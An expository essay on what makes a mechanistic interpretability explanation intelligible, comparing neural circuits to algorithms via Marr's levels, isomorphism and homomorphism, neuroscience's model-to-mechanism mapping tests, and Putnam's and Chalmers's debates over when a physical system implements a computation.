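# What makes a mechanistic interpretability explanation intelligible: matching neural circuits to algorithms

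## Networks, algorithms and the question of a match

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI, and try to work out which algorithm a network's parts carry out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". By this definition, an explanation must describe an algorithm that the network really carries out and that people can understand.

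Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that researchers already know, in an obvious sense, every low-level causal fact about a network, since they can read each number in it and each rule for combining those numbers. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for brains. But someone who reads a list of several billion numbers still has no idea what principles underlie the network's behaviour, so researchers have to derive from the list a much shorter description that is still true of the network.

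### What a network contains

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each holding a number called its activation. The input sets the activations of the first layer. Every later unit takes the activations of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights through many small corrections, and nobody decides in advance what any unit should represent.

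Transformers, the networks behind language models, have the same basic parts in a more complex arrangement. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer reads from that list and adds its result to it. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, while other components process the numbers at each position separately.

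Some units in a network stand for one thing, but many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, so researchers now work with a more flexible notion, the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a direction across many units, that tracks a concept and influences the behaviour connected with it. It notes that researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but that this need not be the only way the model encodes refusal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" for both the vehicle, which is the pattern inside the network, and the content, which is what the pattern stands for. In discussions of circuits, "feature"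 means the vehicle.

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour. In a diagram of the network's whole computation, the circuit consists of the nodes and arrows that contribute to that behaviour. The nodes may be features or whole components. The induction circuit, a well-known example in language models, involves two attention heads. The earlier head marks each word with the identity of the word before it. The later head finds positions marked with the current word and makes the words at those positions more likely to come next. If "Ms Okafor" has already appeared in a text, the two heads make "Okafor" a likely continuation of the next "Ms".

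Those two heads and the connection between them form a circuit. "Find an earlier place where this word occurred and repeat what came next" is an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure with intermediate results that can be named. To say that the circuit carries out the algorithm is to claim further that what happens in the heads corresponds to the steps of the procedure. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the field's work into two phases, finding the circuit and then interpreting it. In much of the work that Barez and colleagues survey, a circuit counts as successful if it recovers the network's performance on a set of examples, and a circuit can pass that test even when nobody knows what it is doing.

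### Task, algorithm, machinery

The usual vocabulary for this gap comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding any information-processing device requires descriptions at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register. The top level describes what the register does and why. It adds prices instead of multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, for instance that the order of the goods doesn't affect the total. The middle level describes how the machine represents numbers, perhaps as decimal numerals, and what algorithm it uses to combine them, perhaps adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level describes the physical parts, such as cogs or transistors.

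These levels constrain one another only loosely. Several algorithms can perform the same task, and one algorithm can run on very different hardware. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as a cash register. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that runs the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

With a trained network, researchers have the bottom level in full and usually know roughly what the task is. They lack the middle. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that without some work of interpretation one can fill it only trivially, by calling the activations the representations and the network's ordinary run from input to output the algorithm. That answer is correct and useless. (Marr's name for the bottom level was "implementation". Philosophers mostly use the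 word for a relation: a network implements an algorithm when it carries that algorithm out.)

The hierarchical equality task has become a standard test case. It presents two pairs of items, and the answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. The task is called hierarchical because it requires comparing two judgements of sameness. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces it to the psychologist David Premack in 1983. Psychologists have since used versions of it to test for abstract thought in infants and animals. Humans and chimpanzees succeed, but pigeons and other primates have not. Some researchers argued, wrongly, that neural networks could not generalise correctly on tasks of this type. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*,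 Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small three-layer network that always gives the right answer, even for items absent from its training data.

The obvious algorithm has three steps, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- B1 says whether the first item equals the second.
- B2 says whether the third item equals the fourth.
- C says whether B1 equals B2, and C is the answer.

The items here are discs, each white or black. For the input white, black, black, black, the first pair differs, so B1 = 0. The second pair matches, so B2 = 1. These are unequal, so C = 0 and the answer is no. For black, white, white, black, both pairs differ, so B1 and B2 are both 0. These are equal, so C = 1 and the answer is yes.

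Other algorithms give the same answers. Geiger and colleagues considered one that computes B1 and then gets from B1 and the last two items to the answer in a single step, and another that copies the first item and does all the computation at the end. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses the same three candidates. All three agree on every input, so correct answers can't distinguish them. Marr remarked that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways, which helps psychologists tell them apart, but a network that makes no mistakes on the task has no failures to compare, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

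Philosophers of science use the term "mechanism" for a set of parts whose activities and organisation together produce a phenomenon. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. A clock works only if its gears are arranged in a particular way, whereas grains of sand can change places without altering the weight of the pile. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Decomposition breaks a capacity into sub-functions, and localisation assigns each sub-function to a part of the system. For the equality task, decomposition might yield B1, B2 and C, and localisation would then mean finding the part of the network that performs B1. That part may be spread across the network rather than confined to a single unit or layer.

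Levels of mechanism are different from Marr's levels. A heart is at a lower level than the body because it is part of the body, but transistors are not parts of an algorithm. *Philosophy of Neuroscience* treats Marr's levels as perspectives, none of which reduces to another. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If they are right, two researchers could locate B1 differently and both have a good explanation, which makes it more important to know what relation between parts and algorithm each has to show.

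### Isomorphism and homomorphism

Mathematics has two candidates for that relation. A British traffic light, which goes through four states in a fixed order, illustrates the difference between them.

| Light now | Light next | Dial | Two-state description |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red and amber | 1 → 2 | steady → changing |
| red and amber | green | 2 → 3 | changing → steady |
| green | amber | 3 → 4 | steady → changing |
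| amber | red | 4 → 1 | changing → steady |

The dial in the third column is isomorphic to the light. An isomorphism is a one-to-one map between two structures that preserves all the relations under consideration, in both directions. The only relation here is "comes next". Red pairs with 1, red and amber with 2, and so on round the cycle, so anyone who knows the dial's position knows which light is showing.

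The last column gives a homomorphism, a structure-preserving map that may send several low-level states to one high-level state. Red and green both become "steady", and the other two lights both become "changing". The map preserves the order of the steps, so from every starting point, advancing the light one step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then advancing the two-state description one step. The map can't be reversed, because "steady" could mean either red or green.

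Suppose one groups the lights by what drivers must do, with green as "go" and the other three as "stop". Red is followed by red and amber, which is also "stop", but red and amber is followed by green, which is "go". This map is not a homomorphism because "stop" does not determine what comes next, even though most people would choose these labels first. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote out machines as tables of this type in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which has sections on both isomorphic and homomorphic machines.

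Most proposed matches between networks and algorithms are like the two-state description. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a hand-built network for the equality task that is small enough to check on paper. Write 0 for a white disc and 1 for a black one, and call the four inputs x1 to x4. The four units of the first hidden layer have the activations ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x3). When the first two discs match, the first two units are both at zero. When the discs differ, exactly one of these units is above zero. So B1 corresponds to this pair of units, and the rule of translation is that B1 = 1 if their activations are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 corresponds to the other pair in the same way. A second hidden layer and an output unit then compute the answer, with an output of zero for yes and above zero for no.

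| Input | First hidden layer | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (no) |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (yes) |

For the two inputs from before, B1 is 0 both times, but the two units it represents hold 0, 1 in one case and 1, 0 in the other. The difference depends on which of the two discs was black, which the algorithm doesn't represent. The algorithm also has nothing that corresponds to the four units of the second hidden layer, and it has seven variables in total, compared with the network's thirteen.

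Larger networks differ from their proposed algorithms in the same ways, but to a greater degree. Their activations can take an enormous range of values, while the variables in an algorithm that a person can follow tend to take only a few. A circuit also leaves out most of the network before anyone interprets it. Losing detail is the purpose, since an algorithm with a separate state for every state of the network would be as hard to read as the network.

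Geiger and colleagues found no group of individual units in their trained network that played the role of B1 well. They found a match only after rotating the coordinates of a layer, so that each new variable mixed the activations of many units. The rotation is one-to-one and loses no information, but the grouping that follows it is many-to-one. The combined map from network to algorithm is therefore strictly a homomorphism, though people sometimes call it an isomorphism. The causal versions of these maps, which the theory of causal abstraction describes, must also hold when an experimenter overrides a variable.

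### Two questions about a match

If someone uses a map of this type to claim that a network carries out the three-step algorithm, we can ask what makes the claim true and what makes it intelligible. The first is the question of implementation, which concerns only the network and the algorithm. The claim is intelligible if a person can use it to reason about the network and, for example, predict the effect of a change. Kästner and Crook describe a case where knowledge of a network's internals was useful in this way. The image model CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "phone" as a phone, which ordinary reliability tests had given no reason to expect. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond to both images and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

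A structural match is sufficient for implementation if every network that matches an algorithm carries it out, and necessary if every network that carries out an algorithm matches it. A single network that matches an algorithm it plainly does not carry out would refute the first claim, and a single network that carries out an algorithm without matching it would refute the second. A match is sufficient for intelligibility if it alone lets a person reason about the network, and necessary if nobody could do so without it.

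Whether a network implements an algorithm and whether that algorithm makes the network intelligible are separate questions, and their answers may differ. Every network is isomorphic to itself, so a complete list of its weights and update rules, read as an algorithm, matches it perfectly. The network carries out that algorithm, but knowing this doesn't help anyone understand it. Isomorphism is therefore not sufficient for intelligibility. Strict isomorphism is probably not necessary for implementation either, because the hand-built network seems a very clear case of carrying out the three-step algorithm even though the map between them is many-to-one. The harder disputes are about these looser maps and how much freedom an interpreter has in choosing them.

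## How neuroscience maps models onto brain mechanisms

Neuroscientists write equations and computer programs that behave like parts of a brain, and philosophers have long argued about which of these models explain anything. A model can fit every measurement and still work nothing like the brain does. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, proposed a test for separating explanations from mere fits. A model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. Their test, model-to-mechanism mapping or 3M, has two clauses:

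- The variables in the model correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism.
- The dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the parts.

This is a structure-preserving map like the one from the traffic light to its two-state description, except that it must preserve causation instead of the relation "comes next".

### A model that passes and a model that only fits

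When a neuron fires, sodium channels in its membrane open and sodium ions rush in, which drives the voltage up. Potassium channels then open, potassium ions flow out, and the voltage falls. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for this process, fitted to recordings from the giant axon of the squid. One of their variables, n, runs from 0 to 1, and the membrane's potassium conductance is proportional to n⁴. They chose the fourth power because it matched the recorded curves. Biologists later found that a potassium channel has four subunits, all of which must shift before the channel opens. If n is the chance that one subunit has shifted, n⁴ is the chance that all four have.

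Under that reading, n corresponds to a part of the mechanism, and its link to the conductance corresponds to a causal relation. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, report that all sides accept the model as mechanistic once its variables stand for subunits of the ion channels. Craver had objected to Hodgkin and Huxley's original equations because some terms were placeholders for things nobody had identified. So the same equations can fail or pass 3M, depending on what we can say their variables stand for.

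The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model, which Kaplan and Craver also examine, fails. If you wag your two index fingers alternately and keep speeding up, at some point they switch, without your meaning it, to mirroring each other. If you start with mirrored movements, no switch occurs. A single equation captures this:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is the phase difference between the fingers, which is 0 when they mirror each other and π when they alternate. The ratio b/a shrinks as the fingers speed up. Both patterns are stable while the ratio is above 1/4, but only the mirrored one is stable below that. The equation predicts the switch to mirrored movement very well, but it doesn't explain the mechanism that produces it. The parameters a and b are chosen to fit the curve, and neither they nor φ stand for a neuron, a muscle or a connection.

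It is less clear how much of a model has to correspond to the mechanism. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, points out that Kaplan, in a separate paper, required only one variable and one dependency to correspond, and added that a model explains better as it gains relevant mechanistic detail. This requirement is much weaker than a homomorphism. Chirimuuta (2013), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, notes that the joint version can be read as requiring every variable to correspond, which would exclude any model with a dummy variable. That reading would rule out much working science.

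Ross and Chirimuuta both reject the idea that more detail is generally better. Ross discusses models that describe a firing neuron with two variables, one for whatever drives the voltage up and one for whatever brings it back down. Neurons with quite different ion channels show the same overall pattern of firing. An explanation of why they share this pattern has to leave out the channels, because the channels differ from neuron to neuron. I think this is right, and it favours maps that send many mechanisms to one description.

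### The two requirements that 3M++ adds

Cao and Yamins extend 3M into 3M++, which specifies much more fully which details a model may drop and what "correspond" means. Their main example is the ventral visual pathway, the series of brain areas that monkeys and humans use to recognise objects. Neurons in V1, an early area, respond to edges. V4 lies further along, and inferior temporal cortex (IT), near the end, carries information about what the objects are.

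Cao and Yamins begin with the way experimenters already describe neurons. People who record from neurons mostly count spikes, average them into firing rates, and ignore nearly all of the cell's chemistry. At that level of detail, the formula for a unit in an artificial network also describes a neuron fairly well. Cao and Yamins treat this formula as a provisional approximation. If neuroscientists find a better formula, they can use it instead without affecting the rest of the argument.

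Next, the model must be able to run on new inputs of the kind the animal gets, such as the pixels of an unfamiliar photograph, and produce the behaviour in question. A diagram with one box per brain area can't classify a photograph, so it is too coarse for this purpose. The right level of detail is the lowest one that still produces the behaviour, and it depends on what the model has to match. A model that only has to match a monkey's average accuracy can leave out more detail than one that has to reproduce the monkey's mistakes.

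Finally, the model must map onto a brain by the same kind of transformation that maps one animal's brain onto another's. No two monkeys have the same visual system, so "the monkey visual system" refers to a population of different systems. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding when two different brains have the same organisation, and Cao and Yamins propose applying the same rule to models. If the model also carries activity from one stage to the next as the brain does, the map between them preserves the order of the steps, as the traffic-light map did.

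Together these requirements exclude some very accurate models. One group trained a seven-layer network that accurately reproduced, on new data, the responses of a single cortical neuron as computed by a detailed biophysical model. But the network's layers don't correspond to seven subsystems of the cell, and its weights don't correspond to anything physical. Describing both more coarsely until they matched would leave only a single box, which couldn't be run. A network with one huge hidden layer is excluded for a different reason. It can in principle approximate whatever a deep network computes, but matching the two would take a more drastic transformation than matching one monkey's brain to another's.

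### Why neurons don't pair off

Two brains differ too much to be compared in the strictest way, by pairing each neuron in one with a neuron in the other that responds identically. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the number of neurons in the human neocortex varies by up to a factor of two between people, so some neurons would have no partner. Neurons in higher areas also depend heavily on experience, so two monkeys with different histories will divide up the work differently. Even one brain may not match itself over time, because cells in the hippocampus that mark an animal's location regularly change which locations they mark.

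What can survive is a match between whole populations. Suppose monkey S and monkey T have two neurons each in some area, with these firing rates for three images:

| Image | S, neuron 1 | S, neuron 2 | T, neuron 1 | T, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

No neuron in T responds like any neuron in S. But T's neuron 1 always equals the sum of S's two neurons, and T's neuron 2 equals S's neuron 2 plus twice S's neuron 1. This linear map is invertible. For example, S's neuron 1 equals T's neuron 2 minus T's neuron 1. The two monkeys' neurons therefore encode the same information along different axes.

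Cao and Yamins have a theoretical and an empirical reason for using linear maps. The theoretical reason is that if two neural populations are linear re-descriptions of each other, a simple linear readout can perform the same tasks equally well from either one. The empirical reason is that, under linear maps, V4 in one monkey looks much more like V4 in another than like IT in the same monkey. One-to-one pairing may still be roughly right in the retina, and linear maps matter more further along the visual pathway.

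Isomorphism holds only in part. An invertible linear map pairs each pattern of activity in S with exactly one pattern in T, so the populations are isomorphic even though the neurons aren't, much as in the rotated layer of the equality network. But the overall map from model to brain is many-to-one, because moving from living cells or computer chips to firing rates permanently discards detail.

### Convolutional networks and the visual areas

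Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, have had the most success under this standard. Researchers build one with about as many layers as the pathway has areas and train it to sort photographs into a thousand categories. They never train it to imitate neurons. Then they show the same images to the network and to a monkey, and use linear regression to express each recorded neuron as a weighted sum of the units in one layer:

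neuron's response ≈ a₁ × unit 1 + a₂ × unit 2 + …

The weighted sum acts as a synthetic neuron, which they compare one-to-one with the real one.

Cao and Yamins, citing a 2014 paper by Yamins and colleagues, report that the network's top layers explain about 50% of the variance in IT responses, a correlation of about 0.7. A perfect fit isn't a reasonable standard, since one monkey's responses don't perfectly predict another's. Citing a personal communication, they put the correlation between monkeys at about 0.8 and conclude that the network explains about 87% of the variance that it could. I can't reproduce that figure from their inputs. Dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives 0.875, and squaring this gives about 77%. By either figure, the fit is good, but the network still misses some of the variance it could explain.

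The controls matter more than the headline number, because a regression with enough units will fit many things. Raw pixels, hand-built models of V1 and V2, and earlier computer vision systems all predicted IT neurons less well than the network did. So did "ideal observers", which were given each object's correct category or all its attributes. Since knowing what is in the picture can't by itself explain the network's advantage, the advantage seems to come from computing that information from pixels.

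The order of the layers also matches the order of the areas, even though the networks weren't trained to produce this match. The top layer predicts IT best, and an intermediate layer predicts V4 best. Early layers resemble early visual cortex in human brain scans, although that comparison used similarities between whole response patterns instead of regression. Early-to-middle layers predict macaque V1 better than models that neuroscientists had designed by hand for that purpose.

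### Are linear maps too loose or too strict?

Cao and Yamins offered linear maps as a first guess but already suspected that such maps were too loose. Many V1 neurons detect edges, but a linear mixture of edge detectors may contain none. Parts of IT have many neurons that respond to faces, but a linear map can make such neurons arbitrarily common or rare. A model could therefore fit well and still lack a feature that every brain has.

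Thobani and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, made this an experimental question. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. They first looked for it among artificial "animals", copies of one image network trained from different random starting points, in which they could measure every unit.

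Linear regression from one copy to another was only moderately accurate in the middle layers because of the networks' activation function, softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is a smooth version of ReLU. The copies were close to linearly related before softplus was applied, less so afterwards, and more so again after the next layer summed its inputs. The researchers called this zippering and accounted for it with a map that undoes softplus, applies a linear transformation and then reapplies softplus. This map was substantially more accurate than linear regression. A much more flexible map, a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns, was hardly more accurate than the softplus map.

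A good map should also distinguish between different layers. For each layer in each copy, the researchers computed a, its average dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies, and b, its average dissimilarity to all other layers. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so it approaches 1 when layers are easy to tell apart. Unit-to-unit matching scored badly because it often failed to match a layer to the same layer in another copy, which made a large. The seven-layer map scored below the zippering map because it was flexible enough to make different layers look alike, which made b small.

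Data from 31 mice, covering six brain areas and 118 visual stimuli, gave broadly the same ranking. Unit matching did worst, linear regression did better, and an approximate version of the zippering map predicted best. In human brain scans, linear regression predicted best, perhaps because the scans are too coarse to show the effect of the activation function. So linear maps seem too strict, because they can't capture the activation function's non-linearity, and also too loose, because they mix neurons more freely than they should. Thobani and colleagues expect the true class of maps to combine a model of the activation function with restricted mixing, but they haven't yet estimated it.

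They also found that the direction of the regression affects the result. Researchers usually predict the brain from the model, and the regression can then ignore model units that resemble nothing in the brain. Predicting the model from the brain exposes those units. One family of networks includes a constraint that makes nearby units respond alike, as nearby neurons do. Linear regression from model to human brain data hardly separated these networks from others, but regression in the opposite direction separated them strongly and favoured a moderate version of the constraint. Recordings sample only some of the neurons, though, and the researchers acknowledge that this may distort the brain-to-model results.

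*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used a known network to simulate odd-one-out judgements like those people make, then fitted candidate networks to them with a linear reweighting. Even with millions of judgements, the network that generated the data fit best less than 80% of the time, and the reweighting improved the fit but made the candidates harder to tell apart. Thobani and colleagues deny any inherent trade-off between predicting well and identifying the mechanism. Their result concerns neural responses rather than behaviour, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. But only the odd-one-out study checked whether the best-fitting candidate was the correct one, and I would want to see that check on neural data before treating a good linear fit as evidence for one model over its rivals.

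### Explaining without mapping to parts

Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, objects to the demand that a model's parts correspond to parts of the brain. One of his examples from cognitive psychology is ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories. It keeps a node for every remembered example, compares each new item with all of them, and uses "attentional gates" to give more weight to the features that matter at the moment. ALCOVE fits a good deal of human data, but the brain may have no place where attention acts as a gate, and its store of examples may be spread over much of the cortex.

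Weiskopf describes three ways in which such models differ from the brain's mechanisms. Modellers may group processes by what they do, regardless of anatomy, as with the gates. They may treat several different processes as one thing. For example, a model of sentence comprehension uses a single quantity called "activation" to stand for neurotransmitter function, metabolic support and connectivity. Or they may include something they know to be false. JIM, a model of object recognition, makes distant units fire together through links with infinite speed, whereas brains synchronise distant regions by other means.

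A defender of 3M can reply that these models are unfinished sketches of mechanisms. Weiskopf answers that filling them in would add more detail of the same functional kind and bring them no closer to anatomy. He also rejects the charge that they merely describe behaviour, because they support interventions. Researchers can damage parts of the program or change what people attend to, and use the models to predict what should follow. The remaining worry is that without anatomical constraints, some strange mapping would make any model true of the brain. Weiskopf dismisses this quickly, on the grounds that behavioural data and consistency with other models already rule out many models.

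That last reply seems to me the weakest, because behaviour alone can't always settle which algorithm a system carries out, as the three candidates for the equality task showed. The rest of his case depends on what we count as a part. The philosopher Stuart Glennan allows parts that are spread across the brain, while Weiskopf thinks this would make the word "mechanism" meaningless. The looser usage looks harmless in artificial networks, since a variable like B1 can be spread over many units and still have an exact, testable definition. On that usage, gates and pooled quantities could count as parts, and only the infinitely fast links clearly would not.

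### Do deep networks explain vision?

Sceptics say that deep networks aren't candidate models of brain mechanisms, because their units don't spike or divide into excitatory and inhibitory types as neurons do, and because the usual training method is biologically implausible. Cao and Yamins reply that these differences may not matter for recognising an object at a glance. Most experiments on that capacity also rely on averaged firing rates, so anyone who rejects the abstraction in the model should reject it in the experiments too. Cao and Yamins concede that the networks leave some of the predictable variance unexplained, and that feedback connections, which these networks lack, will probably be necessary.

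The reply counters the complaint about missing detail, but it gives less support for meeting the causal clause of 3M. The regressions compare how networks and brains respond to the same images. They don't involve changing the activity of a V4 neuron to see whether IT changes as the network predicts. The matching order of layers and areas is suggestive, but a direct test would require that kind of intervention.

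Researchers also disagree about what counts as passing. The Gabor model treats each V1 neuron as a filter for stripes of a certain width and angle in a small patch of the image. Cao and Yamins say the model passes 3M++ because each filter corresponds to one neuron's firing rate. Chirimuuta says it fails 3M completely but is still explanatory because it shows why such filters encode images efficiently. They agree on the facts about V1 but disagree about whether a formula for a cell's responses describes part of a mechanism.

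Even if an artificial network passed 3M++ perfectly, it might be as hard to understand as the biological network it matched. Cao and Yamins accept this. They doubt that the visual system has anything like Marr's middle level, with simple steps and variables that make psychological sense. Instead, they look for intelligibility in how a task constrains any system that learns to perform it.

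## Isomorphism as a theory of what it is to carry out an algorithm

Philosophers of mind asked what it takes to carry out an algorithm long before large neural networks existed, because many of them thought that a mind is a program running on a brain. Their simplest answer, the simple mapping account, keeps the match that 3M requires but drops its causal clause. As set out in *Computation in Context* (2024), the account requires a function f from the system's physical states to the computation's states. Whenever the system is in a state p1 and the computation's rules lead from f(p1) to m2, the system must go into a state p2 for which f(p2) = m2.

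The account requires only a structure-preserving map, and it applies to many kinds of computation. It also makes implementation objective. As Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, whether such a map exists doesn't depend on what anyone believes or finds useful. Cognitive scientists who explain minds by computation need this objectivity, because their explanations would be circular if computation depended on what some mind believed.

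Philosophers often call the map an isomorphism, but Shagrir notes in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that a homomorphism is enough if it covers every relation in the program. On this account, a structural match is sufficient for implementation. Most philosophers reject the account because it implies that a rock runs every program.

### A rock and a wall

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known proof in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns finite automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. Putnam began with automata that take no input.

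Between 12:00 and 12:07, light and gravity from outside keep changing a rock in tiny ways, so Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can call the collection of total states it passes through in the first minute s1, the collection for the second minute s2, and so on. These collections don't overlap. We can then choose an automaton and write its run next to the rock's.

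| Minute from | Rock | Putnam's automaton | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | red |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | red and amber |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | green |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | amber |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | red |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | red and amber |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | green |

Putnam's automaton alternates between A and B. We can match the rock to it by defining a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6". Throughout the seven minutes, a leads to b and b leads to a. The last column shows the same construction for the British traffic light, with "s1 or s5" as red. The construction would work for any other automaton of this type and for any object that never repeats a state.

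Sprevak defends treating "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" as a real state by pointing out that accepted physical states often have this form. A rock can have the same thermal energy under a vast number of arrangements of its atoms, and a computer may store the same value as electrical signals in different components at different times.

John Searle made a similar claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He wrote that the wall behind his back was running the word processor WordStar, because it contained "some pattern of molecule movements that is isomorphic with the formal structure of Wordstar". He reasoned that so much goes on inside a wall that some pattern must fit, but he offered no proof. According to Shagrir, Jack Copeland later proved a version of the claim for any object with enough distinguishable parts. In Copeland's proof, a memory register may correspond to one part of the wall at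 one moment and to a different part at the next.

Putnam and Searle meant the argument that rocks compute as an objection to the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. But the argument also causes trouble for ordinary computer science. Shagrir observes that if it works, a rock already factorises numbers by both a slow algorithm and a fast one, so there is no need to look for better algorithms. Shagrir distinguishes this from the harmless claim that every object implements some automaton, perhaps one with a single state. Objects could still differ in which automata they implement, just as they all have mass but differ in how much.

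Putnam's result for automata with inputs and outputs is less famous but matters more for neural networks. A rock doesn't count as an implementation here, because it doesn't produce the right outputs. But Putnam argued that any system with the right input–output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) gives an example. One machine answers zero to every number. Another works out whether the number is prime and then answers zero regardless. By Putnam's argument, the first machine also tests for primes. A network that solves the hierarchical equality task would likewise carry out all three candidate algorithms, just because the algorithms give the same answers.

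### Runs that never happen

Chalmers objects that Putnam's map covers only one run of the automaton. If the surroundings had been slightly different at 12:01, the rock might have gone into some state outside b. And nothing in the rock corresponds to any automaton states that don't come up in the run. Chalmers therefore requires the map to support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. For every rule that leads from P to Q, it must be true that if the system were in a state that maps to P, however it got there, it would go into a state that maps to Q.

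This rules out Putnam's original construction, but Chalmers shows that it is easy to repair. The repair adds a clock, which is a part of the system that runs reliably through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose an automaton has two separate loops, one between states A and B and one between states C and D. Successive ticks of the clock are mapped to A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and to C, D, C, D when it is at 2. The system may never leave the first loop, but if the dial had been at 2, it would have gone through the second. All the counterfactuals hold, so a rock with a wristwatch inside and a movable mark on its surface implements this automaton and any other automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe anything interesting, because each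 consists of single-file sequences of states that end in loops.

When an automaton takes inputs, its next state can depend on the input. A clock can't imitate this branching because it does the same thing whatever the input, but a system that records its inputs can. Chalmers proves that any system with such a record, a dial and the right input–output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour, even if implementation requires getting the counterfactuals right.

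In the equality task, for example, a device could store the four discs in four memory cells as they arrive and then look up the answer in a list of all sixteen possible inputs. If the three-step algorithm also receives the discs one at a time, its state after two discs is the value of B1. We can therefore map the records 0, 0 and 1, 1 to B1 = 1, and the records 0, 1 and 1, 0 to B1 = 0. The mapping extends to the third and fourth discs in the same way, and it holds for all sixteen inputs, including any that the device never receives. Yet the device never compares the first disc with the second, because whoever draws up the mapping has already done so.

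Shagrir reports that Chalmers, in a later reply, added that the record must affect the output. This excludes a machine whose tape recorder has no effect on its output, but not the lookup device, whose answer depends on all four cells.

Other critics doubt that counterfactuals should matter. Tim Maudlin asked whether blocking an idle part of a brain could change what its owner is experiencing, since it would change what the brain would have done but apparently nothing else. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues against Chalmers from the modest premise that, over a finite period, every open system reproduces the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. If experience depends only on what actually happens, it is hard to maintain that running the right program is enough for having a mind. But explanations of a network still need counterfactuals, because the claim that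 a network compares the first two discs is partly a claim about what it would do with other discs.

### States with parts

Chalmers's main proposal uses automata whose states have components, instead of the unstructured states discussed so far. In a combinatorial state automaton, or CSA, a state is a list [S1, S2, …, Sn], and a rule for each component determines its next value from the previous values of the components and the inputs. A physical system implements a CSA only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the transitions hold for every combination of values the components can take.

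Suppose the controller of a traffic light stores one bit for each lamp, in the order red, amber, green. Red is then [1, 0, 0], red and amber together are [1, 1, 0], green is [0, 0, 1] and amber is [0, 1, 0]. Matching the rock to this controller requires finding three separate regions of the rock that change in response to one another as the controller's bits do, so a minute-by-minute list of the rock's total states is no longer enough.

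Chalmers argues that any physically possible system that implements a complex CSA does so because its parts interact in the way the CSA describes, rather than by keeping records in every component. He considers a system with three components, a, b and c, each of which adds every new input to its own record. This method fails because each component's next state depends only on its own record, while the rules of most CSAs make it depend on the other components too. It works if each component copies the records of all three at every step, but then the records triple in length each time. After 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long as at the start, and no physical system could sustain that growth.

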